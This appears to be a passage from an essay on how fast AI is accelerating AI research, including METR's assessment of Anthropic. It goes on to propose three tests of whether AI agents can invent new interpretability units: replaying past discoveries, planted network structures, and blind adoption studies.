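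METR published an outside check in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). thezvi quotes its main estimates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI, mainly as an assistant to researchers, and sees some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR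 concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that staff with access to the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive on average, while benchmark scores rose only 1.9 times as fast as before. Staff may be overestimating. Another explanation is that AI speeds up only some steps. If about 52% of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest no faster, the overall speed-up would be

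$$\frac{1}{0.48 + 0.52/12} \approx 1.9$$

The slow steps could include waiting for computers as well as deciding what to try, and the published figures don't separate the two.

Forecasts from these figures vary widely. Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's data to Claude leading the company's internal research by mid-2027. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks benchmarks are misleading because they favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. According to him, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. Anthropic's two published figures alone allow very different forecasts. A straight line through them, starting from 1% in February, reaches 51% by February 2027, while a standard S-shaped curve reaches about 92%.

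None of these figures measures whether an agent can propose a new unit. Three tests would come closer.

### Replaying a past discovery

In a replay test, researchers would train a language model only on text from before a unit existed. They would then show it the anomaly, give it a network and tools, and see what it proposed. *The Industrialization of Research* discusses a similar exercise for testing whether an AI system can reproduce the structure of a paradigm shift.

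| Anomaly | Training text must end before | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron responds to cats and cars | 2020 | Proposed directions |
| Small networks arrange numbers in circles | 2024 | Defined feature manifolds |
| The number of latents depends on the dictionary's size | 2025 | Split the weights |
| A linear probe fails on the Othello network | 2023 | Kept directions and changed the labels |
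| Circuits need far more neurons than latents | 2026 | Found fault with the measurements |

The last two rows are controls, because neither case needed a new unit. An agent that proposed a new unit for every anomaly might do well on the first three rows but would fail these two.

A fairer test would compare the agent's proposal with the old unit by how well each predicts the network's behaviour in new cases, instead of requiring the agent to match what people did. In 2020 a judge would have marked "it detects V shapes" as a wrong answer for the cat-and-car neuron, but Cammarata now defends that answer. To succeed, the agent would have to propose a unit that predicts better than the old one on the first three anomalies and keep the old unit on the last two.

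The researchers should also count only the proposal that the agent ranks first. An agent could easily produce 200 distinct proposals, as Claude did on each topic in the 2024 study of research ideas. If one of them were superposition, a judge who already knew the answer would recognize it, but a researcher in 2019 would have had to test them all. A random sample of five would include it only 2.5% of the time.

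Leakage of later knowledge is the main way this test could mislead. A web page with an early date may include comments that readers added years later. Developers also use examples that people or newer models wrote recently to teach a model to follow instructions, and the agent's computer may come with a software package for training SAEs. Even the choice of anomaly is a hint, since nobody in 2017 knew that the cat-and-car neuron would matter more than other odd results. Researchers could reduce this problem by mixing the anomaly with dozens of ordinary findings. Older ideas such as Olshausen and Field's 1996 method are not leaks, because researchers in 2017 had them too.

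Failure could also mislead, because a model trained only on text from before 2020 would have less to learn from and few examples of agents using tools. It might fail because it was weak rather than because agents cannot leave their frame.

Some models have usable cut-off dates. The original GPT-4's training data mostly ends in September 2021, before the SAE work of 2023, though OpenAI acknowledged that a small amount is more recent. GPT-4 is much weaker than the agents of 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's data ends in April 2024, before the papers that proposed parameter components, but after researchers had reported circles and speculated about manifolds.

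The cleanest replay would use a unit that people have found but not yet published. Kirgis and colleagues avoided leakage the same way, by using unpublished papers. A group about to announce a new unit could first give the anomaly to the strongest available agents. Collecting many cases would take years, because researchers have proposed only about one unit a year since 2020.

### Planting a new kind of part

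Researchers could also build a network from a kind of part that no standard unit describes, and give an agent the weights without saying what the parts are. As with a toy model, they would know the answer because they built the network.

For example, suppose a network has to keep track of a yes-or-no property $s$, which is 1 or −1. At token A it stores a number $u$, also 1 or −1, which depends on something irrelevant, such as whether the text has an even number of words. At token B it stores $u \times s$. Several layers later it multiplies the two and gets

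$$u \times (u \times s) = s$$

because $u^2 = 1$. In the layers between, neither token reveals $s$. If all four combinations of $u$ and $s$ are equally common, a probe that reads one token is right half the time, and the best linear probe that reads both is right in three of the four cases. An SAE trained on single tokens would find the direction that holds the number at B, but nobody would find a sensible label for it. Parameter components might pick out the weights that multiply the numbers without showing that the property lies in how the two tokens are related.

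An agent that proposed this relation as the unit could predict that reversing the number at just one token would reverse the network's answer, and that reversing both would leave the answer unchanged.

A weaker agent would probably patch the old unit, for instance by giving each latent a longer label. *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* (2026) separates changes made within a representational language from changes that extend it. One of its examples is the old rule for adding velocities, $w = u + v$. For two velocities of 0.8 times the speed of light, the rule gives 1.6, while relativity gives 0.976. Multiplying every sum by 0.61 would fix that case, but two velocities of 0.01 would then give 0.0122 instead of almost exactly 0.02. When a patch fixes new cases but breaks ones the old rule got right, the language probably needs to change.

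To succeed, an agent would have to describe several different planted structures, and each description would have to predict the effects of new changes about as well as the builder's own. The agent would also have to recognise which networks contain only ordinary directions. If five of ten networks were ordinary, an agent that guessed on each one would sort all ten correctly about once in a thousand attempts.

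A pass could still overstate the agent's ability. The builder thought of the planted part first, so the agent would have found something a person could already imagine. An agent that realises it is solving a puzzle may look for strange structure it would never look for in an ordinary language model, and a small, tidy network makes that structure easier to see. The builder could also make mistakes. The training target in Braun and colleagues' toy model of computation accidentally mixed features, so builders should set the weights by hand or check that the trained network uses the planted part. If the agent failed, the reason might be that the planted structure is harder to find than anything in real networks.

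### Whether researchers adopt it without knowing its origin

In an adoption test, researchers would receive descriptions of and code for several new units, without knowing which came from people and which from agents. The organisers would then wait to see which units the researchers used in their own work. Putting a person's name on an agent's unit would be deceptive, so the participants should agree in advance that some units may come from AI.

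An agent's unit would pass if researchers outside the project used it about as often as the human proposals, on networks or questions that its proposer had not considered. Continued use after they learned where it came from would strengthen the result. High ratings of a proposal wouldn't be enough, since reviewers in the 2024 study gave high novelty scores to ideas that turned out to be old.

The test needs many proposals because researchers adopt so few. Suppose they adopt one human proposal in 20. If agents were exactly as good, a set of 20 agent proposals would still contain no successes 36% of the time, since $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. The test would need 59 proposals to bring that chance below 5%.

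Researchers are also more likely to adopt a unit that comes with working software or resembles what they already know, which has little to do with whether the unit is right. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) describes the challenge of putting machine discoveries into a vocabulary that human scientists can recognise, understand and value. An agent could therefore fail the test because its unit was badly explained, or pass by renaming a familiar one. The organisers would need to search for earlier sources before counting a success.

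A failure might also reflect the researchers' own limits. *Quo Vadis?* raises the possibility that human biases hide some areas of science, and that AI systems could help to find them. People might reject the units they were least able to think of themselves, so the organisers should run the prediction test on every unit, including those that nobody adopts.
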